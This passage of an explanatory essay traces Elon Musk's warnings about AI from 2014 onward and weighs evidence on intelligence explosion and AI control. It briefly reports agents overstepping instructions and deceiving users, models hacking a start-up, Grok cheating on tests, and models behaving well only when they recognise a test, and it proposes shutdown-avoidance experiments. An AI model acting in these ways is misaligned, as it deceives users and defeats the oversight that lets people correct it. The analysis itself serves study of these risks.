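Good's argument has a gap. A machine that designs better than people can improve on itself, but we can't infer from this how long each improvement would take. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never exceeds two years. The result would be an explosion, with any number of improvements fitting into that time until the machine reached a physical limit. But if the easy improvements come first, so that the first takes a year and each later one takes 50% longer than the one before, the machine would still improve itself but there would be no explosion, because the tenth improvement alone would take about 38 years.

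Nobody had data on this in 2014, but some now exists. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's figure for September. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that laboratories publish AI's share of their research, how they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It also says that AI systems cannot yet design and develop their own successors without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

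If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 times as fast, or about 35% faster, which is not an explosion. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 100% human working time would impose no limit. This is a rough guide, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, and it can lead a task without finishing it instantly. But it suggests that automating the last few jobs that still need people could speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones. Eight times as much code is even weaker evidence of an explosion, since more code does not necessarily make a better model.

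Outside checks have not resolved the question. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible reading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

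Musk was right to take self-improvement seriously, but the critics can still say that no intelligence explosion has happened. The best test would be to measure how long each equal gain in AI ability takes, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held steady. If that time keeps shrinking as AI takes over more of the research, Good's argument holds. If it levels off because experiments still need scarce computers, or because the remaining ideas are harder to find, the critics are right to doubt explosive progress.

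### Whether people could stop it

For now, people could almost certainly stop a misbehaving AI system. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived their users. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring would have caught every case had it been in use. The agents METR studied also appear to be far from able to set up a rogue copy that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

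*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's own assessment, which found that this risk was low as of July 2026. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

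If the risk from AI systems is low today, that could be because they are too weak to do much harm or because they are well behaved. METR's finding about rogue copies covers only what agents are able to do, so it leaves open how they would behave if they were more capable. If AI systems are safe only because they are weak, each gain in ability makes them less safe, as Musk's argument would predict. But greater ability need not make them dangerous if they are safe because they accept correction.

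Researchers could tell the two apart by giving agents a realistic chance to avoid being shut down, in a sealed network with human defenders, and repeating the exercise with each new generation. They would learn most from agents that had already shown they could escape when asked to. If those agents still allowed the shutdown when escaping would have helped them finish a task, and did not realise they were being tested, that would be strong evidence against the last premise.

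## The MIT remark and what Musk did afterwards

Sixteen days after his talk with Isaacson, Musk appeared at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's department of aeronautics and astronautics, where the department head interviewed him on stage. *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014*, a short notice on the site SpacePolicyOnline, lists rockets, Mars, Tesla's cars and hyperloops among the topics but doesn't mention AI. AI came up about an hour in, when Musk was taking audience questions.

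### The demon and the spam filter

Miriam Kramer of Live Science (2014), who photographed the event, reported Musk's answer. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", to stop people doing "something very foolish". He then said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and added, "It doesn't work out." He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to the AI he had in mind. He was so absorbed that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat her question.

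| | With Isaacson, 8 October | At MIT, 24 October |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A machine with a harmful goal pursues it | People summon something they wrongly think they can control |
| How serious it is | "A very bad effect", with no ranking | Probably the biggest existential threat |
| Remedy | None in the reports | Regulatory oversight |
| Films mentioned | None in the AI passage | *2001* |

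The MIT answer explains less than the spam example Musk gave Isaacson. A demon is evil before anyone summons it, unlike the machine in that example, so someone who knew only the demon line could reasonably conclude that Musk feared malicious machines. Brooks attacked that fear a few weeks later. But Musk's argument also needs a reason to think that people might fail to stop a dangerous machine, and he had not given Isaacson one. At MIT he suggested one through the story of the pentagram, in which a man overestimates his own control, though he offered no evidence for it.

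Musk himself called his ranking of AI above other threats a guess. To defend it, he would have had to compare AI with nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and Kramer's report contains no such comparison. His call for regulation was also tentative, but the press made it sound firmer. Three days later, Kedmey (2014) wrote in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* that Musk had "called for an international regulatory framework".

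Emerj describes the MIT talk as the first "press-bomb" about Musk and AI. The Washington Post and others reported on it before MIT's video was online, and many of the articles drew far more views than the video. The line was still being quoted in July 2026, when the technology site TechRadar ran it as a quote of the day in Afifi-Sabet's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*.

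We can only infer why this remark became famous and the earlier one didn't. The demon line needs no explanation, while the spam line takes a moment to work out and got a laugh. "Biggest existential threat" also gave editors a ranking to print. The San Francisco talk fell on the eve of Tesla's "D" launch, so reporters who followed Musk had a car launch to cover that week. Vividness alone can't explain the difference, because "delete humans like spam" made a vivid headline too.

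### The deleted forecast

In November Musk posted a comment online that soon disappeared, but Sofge preserved the text. Musk wrote that AI was moving "at a pace close to exponential" and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast that was. He put the risk of serious danger within five years, or "Ten years at most." He added that he was not "crying wolf" about something he didn't understand.

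In the comment, Musk gave a date and a reason to believe him, neither of which was in his answer to Isaacson. The reason was his inside knowledge of DeepMind, but he had lost his stake in the company early that year, so unless people there kept talking to him, that knowledge was many months old.

His deadlines fell in November 2019 and November 2024, and no AI disaster of the kind he feared had happened by either date. The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 came twenty months after the later deadline and fell far short of a catastrophe. Musk forecast a risk, so the lack of a disaster doesn't prove him wrong, but this also makes his forecast almost impossible to refute.

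Musk was more accurate about the speed of AI progress. DeepMind's Go program and OpenAI's GPT-4 both arrived within his ten-year window, and the Go program surprised a leading specialist. In July 2026 he again looked about five years ahead, telling The Economist that AI might surpass human intelligence by then, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Safety grants, OpenAI and Mars

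At first Musk relied on donations and advocacy. In January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, and he was among the first to sign its open letter on AI. At the Boao Forum in China that March, he told Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, that people should put "vastly more effort into AI safety" than into advancing AI. He added that he didn't oppose advancing it. In May he explained the risk to President Obama and suggested regulation. Musk later told Isaacson that "Obama got it" but was not going to do anything about it.

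By October 2015 Musk was thinking about building AI himself. In a joint Vanity Fair interview with the software entrepreneur Sam Altman, he named AI as one of three fields in which he might start another company. "If you don't do something, maybe not doing something is worse," he said. The two men founded OpenAI that year as a non-profit that would publish its software. Over dinner in Palo Alto they had discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would check one another.

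That reasoning addresses the fear that Google would control AI, but it is a much weaker answer to the danger Musk had described to Isaacson. If the trouble is a badly written objective, more independent systems mean more chances to write one. If each system had a 2% chance of going disastrously wrong, the risk of disaster would be 2% with one system and about 18% with ten, unless the other nine could stop the one that failed. Musk was counting on them to stop it, but whether they could would depend on how fast the failing system moved. A machine that improved itself, Musk's own worst case, would leave the others the least time to react.

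Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years. Emails that OpenAI disclosed show that he sought to become its chief executive and grew frustrated when two co-founders said he would hold too much power (Fortune, 2025). He then tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI's leaders refused, and he left the board in 2018.

Musk's view of Mars later shifted. In 2014 he told Isaacson that an apocalypse would more likely than not follow people there. In 2017 he told Vanity Fair that one reason to colonise the planet was to have "a bolt-hole if A.I. goes rogue", as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Both statements can be true. If a hostile AI had a 60% chance of reaching the colony, the colony would still have a 40% chance of surviving, which is a good reason to build it. But Musk had answered "no" when Isaacson asked about escape, and the later quotation includes no explanation for the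 change.

He proposed joining people to the machines as a second defence. His company Neuralink makes brain implants for this purpose, and in 2017 he said a fast enough connection "maybe solves the control problem".

### Building xAI

In Austin in the spring of 2023, Musk told Isaacson that he was starting an AI company because he needed to focus on making AI safe. "I can't just sit around and do nothing," he said. He wanted the company, xAI, to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", which he thought would "probably" want to preserve humanity "because we are an interesting part of the universe".

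The spam argument also applies to this goal. A machine that values people because they are interesting might keep only a few thousand of them, or experiment on them as biologists do on mice. Curiosity may be a better objective than removing spam, but Musk's version still leaves out nearly everything people care about, including whether they are free or in pain.

By the launch of the Grok 4 chatbot in July 2025, Musk was publicly predicting that AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) also quotes him as having "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He called the speed of progress "a little terrifying". The day before the launch, Grok had posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Hetzner concluded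 that Musk had put speed before safety in trying to overtake Altman.

"Most likely good" is consistent with the earlier warnings, because an unlikely disaster can still be the biggest threat. In the Economist interview of July 2026, Musk did not dispute a figure of 10% to 20% for the chance that AI ends humanity. Asked whether he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding, he said yes, and that all anyone could do was lower them. The comparison makes his position look better than it is, because a person who boards a rocket risks his own life, whereas a 10% to 20% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to between 800 million and 1.6 billion expected deaths, mostly of people who never agreed to the risk. His better point was that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, so he could only choose whether to take part.

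That interview became known for Musk's advice to "enjoy the ride". He recorded it the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked a start-up, as The News International noted in *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). At a conference in September, he answered a question about the AI threat by joking that we are all going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* (2026).

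His tone has changed more than his stated view. On 1 December 2026 he told the magazine Tablet that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity was not zero. He still described AI as the most final threat, saying in the same answer that a nuclear war would set civilisation back for a time. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) carried the answer in Chinese.

xAI has had a mixed year. Investors valued it at $230 billion in a funding round that closed early in 2026, and SpaceX then bought it. But by May, TIME (2026) reported that more than 50 employees had left for competitors and that downloads of Grok had fallen by 60% since January. Fewer than 1% of Grok's users paid, against roughly 6% for ChatGPT. Musk also appeared to admit in court that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will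 need to fix deficit* (2026) reports that Musk regrets how long he spent in government and says he should have "focused on AI a little sooner". He has since rebuilt xAI's research and supplied computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### A second interview with Isaacson

Musk made that last admission to Isaacson, who interviewed him again for a podcast released on 20 October 2026, twelve years after the San Francisco talk. The Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published an edited translation. Musk brought up HAL 9000 again, this time explaining that it had orders to deliver the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and that it satisfied both by delivering them dead.

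This resembles the spam example, but Musk drew a narrower lesson from it than he had in 2014. He blamed the contradiction between the orders and concluded that developers must never force an AI to lie. The machine in the spam example kills everyone even though it has only one order and no reason to lie.

He had also dropped the remedy he proposed at MIT, arguing that legislation takes years while models change by the week. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) confirms that he proposed instead that competing laboratories review one another's models before release. In Huxiu's version, each laboratory would give its main competitors a week of full access and would delay the launch if they found, for instance, that the model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them,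 and a week may be too short to catch a model that behaves well when it recognises a test. Musk doubted that OpenAI could take part, because he no longer trusted Altman.

### Two readings of the record

Musk says he built AI because he feared what others would do with it. He testified in the 2026 trial that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist". Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as asking himself, "What would be the opposite of Google? An open-source nonprofit." This testimony served his case, so it proves little alone. His actions before he had an AI company to promote are better evidence. He tried to stop Google buying DeepMind in 2013, and he later gave millions to a non-profit that could not pay him a return. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that evidence submitted before the trial showed him and Altman agreeing in 2015 to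 build AI more safely than Google and Facebook. The most persuasive evidence comes from Altman, who called Musk "a jerk" in 2023 but added, "I think he does really care."

Critics answer that the warnings served his ambitions, or at least never restrained them. He tried to run OpenAI, then to absorb it into Tesla, and later founded xAI as a for-profit competitor. He called for regulation in 2014, yet xAI sued Colorado in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer cited that suit in court to argue that Musk was no "paladin of safety and regulation", according to SOURCE // NEWS. TechRadar reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found it "ironic" that he was building a company in a field he called dangerous. She kept the risk of extinction out of the trial, and the case ended without a ruling on who had been faithful to OpenAI's mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*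 (2026) explains that the jury found he had sued too late.

There is good evidence that Musk was sincerely afraid of AI from 2013 to 2015, but only poor evidence that his fear has made AI safer, and some of his own remarks suggest it has not. He told Isaacson in October that OpenAI's commercial turn had set off the fiercest race in the industry, and that the people who left to found Anthropic had intensified it. Isaacson has heard similar things from other developers. The Hoover Institution's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026) summarises his view that they feel trapped in a race none of them can pause. If so, each developer can sincerely say it is joining because of the others, and each new entrant gives the rest another reason to hurry.

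Joining such a race reduces the danger only if the newcomer is more careful than its competitors or persuades them to be more careful. Grok's record, including the "MechaHitler" posts and Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, in which Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs, is evidence against Musk's company being more careful. Musk could still try to persuade the others. His plan for competitors to inspect models before release requires neither a law nor Altman's agreement, and he could start by giving them the next version of Grok a week before its release.
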